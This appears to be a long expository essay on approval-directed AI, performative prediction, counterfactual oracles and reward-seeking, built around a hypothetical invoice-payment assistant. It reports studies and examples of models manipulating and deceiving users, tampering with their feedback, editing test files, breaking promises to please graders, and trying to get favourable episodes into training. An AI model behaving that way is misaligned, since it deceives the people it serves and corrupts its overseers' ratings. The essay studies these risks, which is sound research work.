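The finance director's ban changed what the accountants would approve, but the assistant didn't cause it. A deployed system can also change what people approve through its own actions. The assistant might attach a note to each payment explaining why new bank accounts are usually harmless, and after a few hundred notes the accountants might agree. It might misinform them by leaving the account's age out of the summary they read. If it also assigns work, it might send doubtful payments to the one accountant who approves nearly everything, which raises the rating without changing anyone's mind. In each case, a prediction of high approval comes true even though the payment is no better.

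Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on feedback from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive those users. When only 2 percent of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with the others. At that rate, an auditor who read 50 randomly chosen conversations would have a 36 percent chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user. Because the users were simulated, the result is better evidence of what this kind of training rewards than of how easily real people can be manipulated.

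### Hugh, Arthur and a belief that fulfils itself

Those models were trained on the scores their own behaviour received. Arthur, the approval-directed system in Christiano's proposal, instead acts on an estimate of what his overseer Hugh would say.

Suppose Arthur can either do nothing or manipulate Hugh. Hugh as he is now would rate doing nothing 0.9 and manipulation 0. A manipulated Hugh would rate doing nothing 0 and manipulation 1. A system that simply maximises the score it will receive manipulates Hugh, because it would then get 1 from the manipulated Hugh, compared with 0.9 from the present Hugh for doing nothing.

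Christiano explained in a forum discussion that Arthur makes a different comparison. When Arthur evaluates an action, he ignores that action's effect on the rater. He has a single estimate, $p$, of the probability that Hugh has been manipulated, and he uses it for both options:

$$\text{do nothing: } 0.9(1-p)+0\cdot p=0.9(1-p),\qquad \text{manipulate: } 0\cdot(1-p)+1\cdot p=p.$$

Arthur manipulates Hugh when $p>0.9(1-p)$, or $p>0.9/1.9$, which is about 0.47. At $p=0.1$, he expects 0.81 for doing nothing and 0.1 for manipulation, so he does nothing. At $p=0.6$, he expects 0.36 for doing nothing and 0.6 for manipulation, so he manipulates Hugh.

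If nobody else could manipulate Hugh, $p$ is Arthur's belief about whether he will do so himself. If Arthur is sure he will, he does, and if he is sure he won't, he doesn't, so either belief turns out to be right. Hugh's ratings don't determine which belief Arthur holds, and Christiano thought it hard to know what would happen. Outsiders can also raise $p$. If Arthur thinks there is a 60 percent chance that a fraudster has already manipulated Hugh, he will do what Hugh would approve after that manipulation.

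Manipulation can mislead Arthur only if it changes the order in which Hugh ranks the options, so a uniform change in Hugh's ratings doesn't cause this problem. Suppose one action would make Hugh add 0.2 to every rating, but Hugh always rates the alternative 0.1 higher than that action. The score maximiser takes the first action because the 0.2 increase outweighs the 0.1 difference. Arthur takes the alternative whatever he believes about Hugh, because Hugh always rates it higher.

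Christiano relied more on two other protections. One is to give Arthur so few options at a time that none is likely to amount to an attack. The other is to define approval as the rating Hugh would give if the action did not happen.

### Stable predictions and good ones

A prediction can change the outcome it predicts, even if no system is trying to manipulate anyone. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that predicts a high risk of default, charges a high interest rate because of it, and so makes default more likely. The paper calls such predictions *performative*. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes the effect as a distribution shift in response to deployment.

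In the notation of Perdomo and colleagues, a model with parameters $\theta$ meets data $Z$ from a distribution $\mathcal D(\theta)$ that depends on the model. Its average loss in use is the *performative risk*,

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta)=\mathbb E_{Z\sim\mathcal D(\theta)}\,\ell(Z;\theta).$$

A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is *performatively stable* if no other model would do better on the data that this model produces, so retraining it on those data changes nothing.

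Suppose the assistant displays its predicted approval rate next to payments of a certain kind, and the accountants partly defer to it. They would approve 70 percent of these payments if the screen showed 50 percent, and every ten points added to the displayed rate raises their actual rate by two points. A first model predicts 70 percent, and they approve 74. The company retrains it to predict 74, and they approve 74.8. Further retraining moves the prediction toward 75 percent, where it matches the actual approval rate. The prediction is then stable and looks perfectly accurate, although the display is still influencing the accountants.

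A system that minimised its squared error in use would display 83.3 percent, even though the accountants would then approve only 76.7 percent. The exaggeration costs some accuracy, but it also pushes approval further from an even split, which makes individual decisions easier to predict. The expected squared error falls from 0.1875 to 0.1833. (These figures come from a biased-coin example in which Perdomo and colleagues measure predictions as distances from one half. The stable distance is $\mu/(1-\varepsilon)$ and the optimal one $\mu/(1-2\varepsilon)$, here with $\mu=\varepsilon=0.2$.)

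Retraining converges if the data respond weakly enough to the model and the loss is suitably well behaved, but it can converge on the worst possible model. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) gives an example with one parameter and the loss $-\beta\theta z+\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\theta^2$, where the data point $z$ always equals $\varepsilon\theta$. If $\beta=\gamma=1$, $\varepsilon=0.75$ and $\theta$ lies between −1 and 1, the performative risk is $-\theta^2/4$, which is highest at $\theta=0$. Each retraining multiplies $\theta$ by 0.75. A company that starts at 1, one of the two best models, moves to 0.75, then 0.56, and approaches 0, with its losses rising each time.

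A company can judge stability using only the data its own model produced. Optimality is "inherently a counterfactual statement", according to *From Fairness to Infinity* (2024), because it depends on data that other models would have produced. Checking predictions against outcomes won't reveal a model's influence on its data, since *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows how to find predictors that shape their own data and still make predictions computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes.

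Several predictions can also be stable, with very different consequences. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper's AI that publishes the probability of a bank run, which readers consult before deciding whether to withdraw their money. In their example, forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 percent would each be accurate once published. If the newspaper kept updating its forecast to match the risk created by the previous one, it would end at 10 percent if it started below 60, and at 90 percent if it started above 60. A standard accuracy score gives the 10 and 90 percent forecasts the same expected score, so it provides no reason to prefer the one that makes a run less likely.

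### Scoring answers that nobody reads

A company could remove the reward for influence by scoring predictions only when they had no chance to influence anyone. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose this for an *oracle*, an AI system that only answers questions. On a small random fraction of occasions, software hides the answer from everyone, waits for the outcome and scores the answer. On all other occasions people read the answer, but the oracle gets a reward of zero whatever it was. If $E$ is the *erasure* of the answer, $F$ the quantity to be predicted, $o$ the oracle's answer and $S$ a scoring rule that rewards honest estimates, then

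$$R=I_E\,S(F,o),\qquad o^*=\mathbb E[F\mid E],$$

where $I_E$ is 1 if the software erases the answer and 0 otherwise. The best answer is the expected outcome in a world where nobody reads it. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) confirms with a diagram of causes and effects that the oracle has no incentive to influence the actual world, because the actual world doesn't affect its reward.

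Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70 percent of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60 percent of the forecast. If a company would have earned 6, publishing a forecast of 6 raised its profit to 7.8. The network was rewarded only for accuracy on forecasts that were erased instead of published, so its error fell to zero on erased forecasts but not on published ones, as the design intends. A published forecast of 10.5 would have come true, since $0.7\times6+0.6\times10.5=10.5$, but training did not reward that forecast.

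In the invoice company, erasure would mean withholding the assistant's note and having an accountant rate the proposed decision from the original documents. The assistant would then predict the rating of someone who had not read its note. This removes the reward for misleading notes, but also for helpful ones, such as a warning that a purchase order is forged. Erasure also removes only the current note, so if the accountant has read hundreds of earlier notes about new bank accounts, her rating will still reflect them.

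Erasure also requires someone to find out the correct answer afterward. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that an oracle can usefully predict whether a medical treatment will work only if people test the treatment after an erasure. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes a version in which erasures happen only in the world model the system uses for planning. The prediction then depends on how well that model represents a world where nobody reads the system's answer.

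The forum post *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* connects the design to Christiano's counterfactual oversight, which also relies on an unpredictable random draw. The post claimed that cheating was impossible if a secure program only compared the answer with an independently produced label, though its author later doubted this. Alex Turner objected in the comments that a physical machine computes the score, so the oracle could still affect it. An oracle that minimises its real error and one that minimises the recorded error behave identically in training until the second can tamper with the record.

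Another comment describes what could happen if several groups built such oracles independently. Suppose two newspapers publish forecasts for the company that would earn 6, and each erases 1 percent of its forecasts by its own random draw. When one newspaper erases its forecast, the other's is nearly always in print, so each oracle learns to predict a profit that the other has influenced. If both settle on the same forecast $o$, then

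$$o=0.01\times6+0.99\,(0.7\times6+0.6\,o),$$

which gives about 10.4. Each newspaper scored its oracle only on forecasts that nobody read, yet together the oracles have come close to the self-fulfilling 10.5. If one shared draw erased both forecasts at once, each oracle would predict 6. Two assistants from different vendors, each writing notes to the same accountants, would need the same coordination.

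Using several predictors can also help if someone scores them together. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) considers a person who asks for a prediction about each available action and then chooses one. A single predictor can get a better score by lying. Suppose one action succeeds half the time and another a quarter of the time. Honest predictions lead the person to choose the first. If the predictor claims that the first succeeds only 20 percent of the time, the person chooses the second, whose result is easier to predict, and the predictor's expected logarithmic score improves from −0.69 to −0.56.

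Hudson's solution is to give each predictor its own score minus the average score of the others. A predictor then gains no advantage by steering the person towards a more predictable action, because doing so helps all the predictors equally. The main theorems assume that every predictor knows the true probabilities and that the person's preferences are fixed, so they don't cover cases where the predictions change an accountant's preferences.

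### Rating an action the system did not take

*Decoupled approval* separates the action a system takes from the action people rate. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), the system draws two actions independently from its policy $\pi$ at each step. It carries out one, $a$, and asks the supervisor to rate the other, $k$. Training makes $k$ more or less likely according to that rating.

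Suppose the action that the system takes adds some amount $c$ to whatever rating comes next. If $\delta(k)$ is the supervisor's real opinion of $k$, the average training update is proportional to

$$\mathbb E\left[(\delta(k)+c)\nabla\log\pi(k)\right]=\mathbb E\left[\delta(k)\nabla\log\pi(k)\right]+\mathbb E[c]\;\mathbb E\left[\nabla\log\pi(k)\right].$$

The last term splits into two factors because $a$ and $k$ are independent. The second factor is always zero because the probabilities of all actions sum to 1, so the distortion does not change the average update.

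For example, suppose an honest summary deserves a rating of 0.9 and a flattering one deserves 0.1, but flattery makes the accountant add 1 to her next rating. If she rates the summary she just received, the honest one gets 0.9 and the flattering one gets 1.1, so training favours flattery. Under decoupled approval, if the system sends each kind half the time, flattery raises the average rating of both kinds by 0.5. The honest summary then averages 1.4 and the flattering one 0.6, so training favours honesty.

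Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated three-dimensional world where an agent collected apples. The agent's feedback was stored as the distance between two blocks, and the agent could push or throw the blocks. A program trained on the true rewards acted as the supervisor. The researchers used two common learning methods: Q-learning, which estimates a value for each action, and policy gradients, which adjust action probabilities directly.

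| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Q-learning, rating the action taken | 26% | 9.5 |
| Q-learning, decoupled | 12% | 11.9 |
| Policy gradients, rating the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Policy gradients, decoupled | 6% | 13.7 |
| Standard, with feedback the agent could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

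The agent in the last row had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6 percent is a reasonable baseline for accidental disturbance. Much of the improvement came from training on approval of single actions, which gave agents no reason to look for the blocks. Decoupling reduced tampering further. The detector failed because the agent learned to move the blocks a little at a time.

The proof assumes that tampering changes every rating equally. Uesato and colleagues consider this assumption too strong for many real settings, and they identify an exception in *self-aggrandizing* actions, which raise their own ratings. Manipulating Hugh is such an action. If decoupled approval trained Arthur while he manipulated Hugh with probability $p$, the average rating would be $0.9(1-p)$ for doing nothing and $p$ for manipulation, as in the earlier calculation. Training would make manipulation rarer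 if $p$ were below 0.47 and more common if it were above.

Uesato and colleagues suspect that the method can still work if self-aggrandizing actions are rare enough at each step. That seems right when the effect wears off between ratings. But if Arthur has a 1 percent chance of manipulating Hugh at each decision and Hugh never recovers, the probability that Hugh has been manipulated is about 0.47 after 64 decisions. The method also needs a supervisor who keeps rating actions whose consequences she never sees.

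### Whose earlier preferences should count

A third design uses the opinions people held before the system acted. If the company kept its spring predictor, for example, no note that the assistant wrote in autumn could change the predicted ratings. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, analyse this option and seven others. They write $\theta_t$ for everything about a person at time $t$ that affects their judgement, including beliefs and emotions, and $R_{\theta_t}$ for the rewards that person would give. A system can maximise the rewards given by the person at each moment or by the person at the start:

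$$\sum_t R_{\theta_t}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\qquad\text{or}\qquad \sum_t R_{\theta_0}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}),$$

where $s_t$ is the situation and $a_t$ the system's action.

In one example, Bob doesn't want an AI system to show him conspiracy theories, but he would welcome them if he became a believer. He rates the first exposure −100 and each later one 100. If the system adds up the ratings Bob gives at each moment, converting him scores higher than leaving him alone once it plans more than two steps ahead. If it judges every step by his original preferences, leaving him alone is best. But if Bob is already a believer when the system learns his preferences, a system using the second rule would keep him one, and would try to change his mind back if he stopped believing by chance.

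A system that follows people's earlier preferences may still change those preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that follows his original preferences encourages him to become a poet and keeps encouraging him after he regrets it.

"Before the action" can also refer to different times. If the company uses the accountants' views from just before each payment, the assistant can shift those views gradually. Suppose the assistant's notes raise the accountants' rating of payments to new accounts by a tenth of a point each week. Their views barely change from one week to the next, but after a year the rating has risen by about five points out of ten. Using their views from spring prevents this, but it also ignores the finance director's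 ban, which the company had good reason to adopt.

Carroll and colleagues consider using the preferences people would have developed without the system. This baseline would include the ban and exclude the effect of the notes. But someone has to estimate this counterfactual too, and it doesn't count it as a benefit when the system improves people's judgement, which is what a tutor or a therapy chatbot is meant to do. Derek's assistant would still push him into poetry, because he would have kept his ambition without it.

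Their most cautious proposal allows a policy $\pi$ only if every set of preferences the person could come to have would favour it at least as much as inaction:

$$\mathrm{EU}_\theta(\pi)\ge \mathrm{EU}_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}})\quad\text{for every }\theta,$$

where $\mathrm{EU}_\theta$ is the expected total reward as judged by $\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of doing nothing. Teaching the accountants to spot forged orders would probably pass this test, since they would be glad of it both before and after. The notes about new bank accounts would fail it if the accountants objected to them beforehand. In Bob's case, only doing nothing passes. Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight options either risk unwanted influence or are too cautious to be practical, though they point out that people generally manage to help one another acceptably without having solved this problem.

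## Models that seek the grader's approval when nothing is graded

Training on ratings can produce a system that seeks approval without anyone designing it to. Suppose the company ships the invoice assistant as a policy alone, with no approval predictor. In spring the accountants gave higher scores to decisions that came with a full explanation, and the assistant now writes full explanations. It may do this out of something like habit, or it may represent the accountants as its graders, work out what they reward, and do that. The difference shows only when something changes, such as when the assistant reads a memo announcing that the graders now care only about speed. It will then stop writing full explanations if it was following its graders, but continue if it was acting out of habit.

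A July 2026 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, calls this second tendency reward-seeking. The study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), defines it as the degree to which a model represents its grader and conditions its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. The grader can be a reward model in training, the scorer of a test, or a monitor of a deployed system. The study measures reward-seeking on a particular kind of task, because a model might attend to graders when it writes code and ignore them in conversation. The definition covers pursuing the grader's approval for its own sake (*terminal* reward-seeking) and pursuing it for some further end, such as avoiding retraining (*instrumental* reward-seeking).

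Reward hacking means, more narrowly, getting a high score by a route the developers didn't intend. A model can do this with no notion of a grader, for instance by always marking difficult software tests "skip". Conversely, a reward-seeker may work honestly if it expects honest work to score best. Reasoning about oversight, which OpenAI researchers call *metagaming*, is different from both, because a model can speculate at length about who is checking its work and then do exactly what the user asked.

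### Why training can favour it

A model that seeks the grader's approval scores well under almost any reward function, and its advantage is greatest where the ratings are wrong. In the discussion with Ngo about reward, Christiano described a chain from doing the task, to people thinking it is done, to high reward, to the weights that training keeps. Human ratings don't track real success perfectly, so in many training cases the reward doesn't match whether the task was done. An invoice assistant that withheld payment on the perfectly forged order would score lower than one that paid it.

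Ngo supported his doubt that a model would learn such a goal by arguing that people find it easier to care about their children, whom they can see, than about their genes. Christiano thought the comparison unfair, since a capable model will understand that it is being trained on rewards, whereas our ancestors didn't know about genes. He added that people do want a legacy after death, which they will never observe. But he conceded that a "soup of heuristics", a mixture of habits that each tend to earn reward, might score nearly as well as deliberate reward-seeking. If so, knowing that training favors high scores isn't enough to predict which of the two it will produce, and he put the odds at about even.

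Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds a simplicity argument for reward-seeking. Seeking reward is a single goal that works on every training task. A *schemer*, which seeks reward only to gain power later, needs the same behaviour plus a rule for when to drop it. Training never uses that rule, so the system might lose it. The same argument favours several similar goals, including staying deployed whatever the reward.

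More varied training may not remove the tendency. The agents that ran past the coin improved once the training levels included coins in other places, because running to the right earned less reward on those levels. A reward-seeker's wrong goal is the reward itself, so successfully pursuing it never earns less in training than pursuing the intended goal. Training can still penalise a reward-seeker for misjudging its grader, but that mostly teaches it to judge the grader better.

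### Asking a model to choose between its grader and its user

Some models already write about their graders without prompting. OpenAI's o3 reasons in text before it answers, and its developers saved copies of it, or *checkpoints*, during training. In one test, the user asked a late checkpoint for an odd number, while a stray block of metadata described a grader that rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4. On tests built to bring out such behaviour, two o3 checkpoints reasoned about the grader in 30 to 32 percent of transcripts and took actions aimed at it in 39 to 42 percent. In some transcripts the model took these actions without mentioning the grader, so counting mentions would understate the behaviour. Højmark and colleagues also cite a finding by the AI company Anthropic, which monitored a model's internal activity and detected grader awareness in about 5 percent of sampled training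 episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading.

The direct experiment, stating the grader's preference in the prompt and seeing whether the model complies, is unreliable because capable models recognise it as a test. One model reasoned that it should side with the user because the real graders would reward that, so it appeared not to be seeking reward when it was.

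Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what the models believed before the test began. They used *synthetic document finetuning*, in which a language model writes thousands of memos, news articles and training manuals as if a false claim were true, and researchers then train the model under study on them. They created a separate set of documents for each of four authorities: an automatic OpenAI code grader, the users of coding assistants, OpenAI's leadership, and a fictional EU regulation that served as a control. In each set, the authority favoured one option in a trivial choice of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Each set contained about 4,600 documents and 10 million tokens (the word fragments that models process). The documents described these preferences but never showed an AI acting on them, because a model might simply imitate what it read.

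Teaching a model about one authority at a time didn't reveal whose approval it was seeking. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required a certain style, inferred that the leadership must support EU law, and adopted the style. Likewise, a model that learns what its grader prefers may conclude that users want the same thing, and comply for the users' sake.

The solution was to set two authorities against each other and train two copies of the model on opposite worlds. In one, the grader $G$ prefers a feature $f$ and the other party $D$ prefers its opposite, $\neg f$. In the other, the preferences are swapped. The researchers' shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), defines

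$$\text{grader gap}=R(G_f,D_{\neg f})-R(G_{\neg f},D_f),$$

where $R$ is the share of outputs that have the feature. If the first copy uses double quotes in 80 percent of its programs and the second in 30 percent, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. A model that always uses double quotes, or that chooses at random, has a gap of zero, and one that sides with the other party has a negative gap.

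Percentages are awkward when a model already uses a feature nearly always or nearly never, because the rate has little room to move. To average over features and tasks, the researchers therefore convert each rate to log-odds before subtracting. If the feature appears in a share $p_1$ of the first copy's outputs and a share $p_2$ of the second's, the gap becomes

$$\ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1}-\ln\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}.$$

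On this scale a rise from 50 to 60 percent counts about as much as a rise from 90 to 93.

Højmark and colleagues first tested the method on three copies of gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI has published. They trained one copy to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please the leadership, so they knew which authority the method should identify. On short programming tasks, it identified the right one for all three copies. With the grader set against the users, for example, the grader-pleasing copy had a gap of 81 points. But on three other sets of tasks, the user-pleasing copy leaned slightly towards the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the copy, which had learned its role least well, and point out that the original model already leaned towards the grader. But they measured that lean with the same method, so it could also come from a bias in the documents.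 Such a bias should affect every version of a model about equally, so a change in the gap between versions is better evidence than the size of any single gap.

### What happened over o3's training

The main experiment used four checkpoints from a reinforcement-learning run that trained o3 for capability, without safety training. The researchers finetuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of six pairs of authorities, three style features and two directions, and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the early to the late checkpoints, whether the grader was paired with the users, the leadership or EU law. Gaps within pairs that didn't include the grader changed comparatively little, which suggests that the model had not simply become more responsive to documents about authorities in general.

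The rise was clear on short Python tasks and on a task about broken promises, but weaker and mixed on programming exercises that the model solved as an agent and on coding tasks combined with an ethical dilemma. The researchers tested several explanations for the trend, and none was adequate. Two of these were that later checkpoints absorb the documents better, and that they recall the documents more often because they reason for longer.

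The next experiment tested honesty instead of the use of quotation marks. In the broken-promises task, the model has to edit a file but isn't allowed to use the editing tool. A supervisor will give it permission only if it promises never to use that tool, so it can finish the job only by breaking its promise. One copy of each checkpoint had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

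| Checkpoint | Broke promise: grader rewards completion | Broke promise: grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Each percentage comes from about 300 attempts, so the margin of error is roughly 7 points for the early gap and 5 for the late one. In log-odds, the gap rises from about 0.7 to 4.2. The gap was also small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one on a second task, in which the model faces penalties unless it falsifies a regulatory report.

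The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before it had seen any documents as it did after learning that the grader rewarded completion, so the 87 percent is not evidence that the documents made it dishonest. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty made it keep its promise. This is what one would expect if the late checkpoint already acted as though graders reward completion. However, the documents also made honesty more prominent in general, which may be why both copies of the early checkpoint broke the promise much less often than they had at the start.

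Højmark and colleagues also measured two models that Redwood Research had trained to hack coding tests by editing the test files. When the models chose between a compact list expression and a loop on short Python tasks, the mean gap across the three rivals to the grader rose from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Nothing in the documents mentioned editing test files, so the models had apparently learned something broader than that one hack. Redwood's independent impression was that gpt-oss-120b learned reward-seeking faster than Kimi did.

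### How far the measurements reach

The checkpoints had no safety training, so the 87 percent isn't an estimate of how the o3 that OpenAI released would behave. The trend comes from a single training run, and most of the tasks were short programming exercises. Each reported rate comes from one finetuned copy. The researchers repeated one setting five times on a smaller model, and the final rates were within 4 points of each other. However, those runs used an earlier version of the procedure, and their five sets of documents overlapped by more than 80 percent.

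The method also changes the model it measures. Højmark and colleagues assume that the documents change only the intended beliefs, but they did not broadly compare the models' responses to unrelated prompts before and after training. In complicated tasks, the models often failed to recall what they had learned. A gap near zero could therefore mean that a new model doesn't seek reward, or that training it on the documents didn't work.

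For a system that nobody rates after deployment, the study's most important limitation is that the documents always included a grader. The study shows how a model's behaviour changes with its beliefs about what the grader rewards, but not what happens when it believes there is no grader. Another limitation is that the grader was a program, so the results bear only indirectly on training with human ratings.

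### Would it try to get its work rated?

Ngo wrote that whenever people deployed a reward-seeking model without intending to reward it, its main priority would be to persuade them to put the episode into the training data. He thought this behavior would be easy to notice, and he took the strange prediction as a reason to doubt that a general goal of reward makes sense.

Suppose the company rates one in 200 decisions at random, along with every decision that triggers an alarm. A correct payment earns 9 and has a 0.005 chance of a rating. Paying the same invoice twice earns 1 and always gets rated. Let $q(a)$ be the chance that action $a$ gets its episode into training and $r(a)$ the rating it would then receive. The two sides of the dispute expect a reward-seeker to maximise different things:

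$$q(a)\,r(a)\qquad\text{or}\qquad r(a).$$

A system that maximises the product gets 0.045 for the correct payment and 1 for the double payment, so it pays twice. A system that maximises the rating *given that* the episode enters training compares 9 with 1, so it pays correctly. If the company subtracted 10 from every rating, the product would be −0.005 for the correct payment and −9 for the double payment, and the first system would pay correctly too. Ngo noticed that the first system's choice depends on the zero point of reward, and pointed out that this zero point is arbitrary.

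Christiano replied that training selects for the second kind of system. If a model gave up reward to make an episode more likely to enter training, the training algorithm would make that behaviour rarer. Whether this happens depends on the algorithm. The simplest policy-gradient method makes each rated action more likely in proportion to its rating. With only positive ratings, its average update favours actions with a high product $q(a)\,r(a)$, so it would favour the double payment. Standard methods first subtract a baseline, such as the average rating, so the double payment's rating of 1 makes that action less likely. For these methods, Christiano's answer holds in the invoice example.

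Ngo then proposed a harder case, in which developers credibly tell a model that they will train on its episode only if it misbehaves badly. A model that maximises reward given that the episode is used would misbehave just enough to qualify. Christiano answered that the misbehaviour would still earn a low reward, so training would teach the model to ignore its influence on selection. His argument holds if the algorithm compares those rewards with the rewards of ordinary episodes. If the algorithm used only misbehaving episodes and took their average reward as the baseline, it would favour mild over severe misbehaviour and do little to restore good conduct.

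Both arguments assume that the model's actions affected selection during training, but at the invoice company they didn't. Every spring episode that shaped the assistant was in the training data whatever the assistant did, so $q(a)$ was always 1. The two objectives therefore gave identical scores, and training on those episodes couldn't favour either one. If the assistant began to attract attention in autumn, the correction Christiano describes would require someone to rate the result and train on it.

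### Carrying on as if graded

A less dramatic prediction is that a reward-seeker will keep behaving much as it did in training. Christiano expected this when any episode might be used for training, since a model often can't tell whether developers will train on the current one. He added that people would be especially likely to train on episodes where the model behaved worse. Redwood Research agrees that the model may act as though it were in training, and thinks developers may well do whatever is needed to make reward-seekers useful, including training them during deployment.

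Redwood's analysis distinguishes two kinds of approval-seeking model by how they treat the possibility that they are in training. A *conditioning* seeker acts as if it is in training, however unlikely that seems, while a *non-conditioning* one weights that possibility by its probability $p$. Suppose that checking a supplier's details adds 0.5 to the expected rating, while some other tendency left over from training favours skipping the check by 0.01. A non-conditioning assistant checks when $0.5p>0.01$, which means when $p$ is above 2 percent. If $p$ never fell below 10 percent in spring, it checked every supplier then. It stops once it is 99.9 percent sure that nobody is grading it, so $p$ is 0.1 percent. A conditioning assistant checks every supplier in both cases.

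There is a theoretical reason to expect conditioning, because a model that slacks off whenever it wrongly thinks it is unobserved will lose reward in training. But the pressure is weak if the model was never as confident that it was unobserved during training as it later becomes in deployment. In the example, both assistants had perfect records in spring. The leftover tendency could also be good. A non-conditioning assistant that really cares somewhat about the company might do better unobserved, since it would no longer have a reason to impress anyone.

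An assistant that acts as if it is being graded may still act badly. If it imagines the accountants from spring as its graders, it pays the twelve-day-old bank account, as they would have wanted. A more capable reward-seeker might read the finance director's memo, expect any present-day grader to enforce the ban, and hold the invoice. It could therefore adapt to new rules faster than a predictor that hasn't been updated since spring. It would still pay the forged order, because the forgery would also fool the grader it imagines.

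Højmark and colleagues are less confident that behaviour would stay the same. Where no grader exists, the approval the model was tracking is undefined, and nothing ties its behaviour to what the developers intended. An instrumental reward-seeker would have a clearer reason to change, since it gains nothing by pleasing graders who can no longer affect it.

Redwood also doubts that the goal would last if the system reflected on it much. A system that wants reward in the current episode doesn't thereby want to keep that goal in the next one, so even a small long-term goal may replace it as the system reflects. "Reward" also applies poorly to many situations a powerful system could consider, such as having full control of its own reward process. New goals might then spread between copies of the system through shared memory. This is speculation about systems more capable and more reflective than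 the o3 checkpoints, and the study did not test it.

Developers could look for reward-seeking before deployment with what Redwood calls an *honest test*. They truthfully offer the AI control of its own weights and training inside an isolated container and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. An ideal reward-seeker would accept, even if the developers then decided not to deploy it. A system that seeks to stay deployed would decline and go undetected. A reward-seeker might also decline because it doesn't believe the offer, and training against the test could teach it not to believe such offers.

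### Approval from someone who isn't there

People often act for the approval of someone who will never know what they did. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, uses this to defend Christiano's idea of approval-directed systems, although he rejects Christiano's methods for building them. In his example, Alex admires Hugh, who prizes honesty. Alex wants Hugh's praise and could probably get it by tricking Hugh into thinking Alex is honest. But when Alex considers the trick, he imagines Hugh being appalled by it, so the plan seems bad to him even though its result would please Hugh.

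Byrnes attributes this to a hypothesised drive he calls *Approval Reward*, which gives people a small burst of pleasure when they think of themselves as someone an admired person would approve of. His everyday example is pride in one's own honesty. He says people sometimes act on such pride when they are sure nobody will find out, or even when they expect the people they care about most to despise them for it. The admired person can be long dead or fictional. He allows that other motives can outweigh the desire for the imagined Hugh's approval, and that the imagined Hugh may hold opinions the real one doesn't.

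If Byrnes is right, approval can guide behaviour long after the person who gave it is gone. His account is weaker evidence about trained models. In Byrnes's account, the brain itself supplies a reward when a person thinks of a plan, and continues to do so after Hugh dies. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward comes from a grader outside the model and stops when training stops. The model may keep whatever dispositions its weights encode, but training doesn't ensure that it will imagine an overseer judging its plans before it carries them out.

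Byrnes says he has no design for building one and names two obstacles. The learned stand-in for the overseer may differ from the real person, and it may be unable to judge plans that rely on concepts the overseer never had. One commenter asked what would happen if an AI came to want the approval of other AIs instead of people's. Another raised the first obstacle, objecting that no feedback corrects imagined approval if it diverges from what is actually good. Byrnes replied that he was collecting examples of what minds can do and wasn't proposing to copy human pride into machines. The invoice assistant had only one spring of people's approval, while a person's self-image, in Byrnes's view, grows out of a lifetime of it.

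## Collecting some ratings after deployment

The company could continue to rate a few of the assistant's decisions, so that the assistant has approval data from more than one spring. Christiano's *Human in counterfactual loop* describes a detailed plan for doing this, called counterfactual oversight, and compares it with three familiar arrangements. A fully autonomous system acts without supervision, a system with a human *in* the loop does what a person tells it to do, and a human *on* the loop watches the system and can override it. With a human in the *counterfactual* loop, the system does what it predicts a person would have told it to do, and occasionally consults a person.

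For the invoice assistant, the procedure has four steps:

1. The approval predictor estimates the rating of each possible action, and the assistant takes the action with the highest estimate.
2. Software flips a biased coin whose result the assistant can't predict.
3. If the coin comes up heads, an accountant rates the decision. She can take hours or weeks, because the assistant has already acted.
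4. The new rating joins the training data, and the predictor's weights move to fit it.

If the coin comes up tails, nobody rates the decision. In Christiano's original version, the software flips the coin first, and the assistant acts on the predicted rating either way. His Arbital post on training data puts the random draw after the decision, which is safer because there is no result for the assistant to discover while it is deciding.

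The predictor's target is the sampled rating. If $C=1$ means heads, that is

$$\mathbb E\left[R\mid x,a,C=1\right],$$

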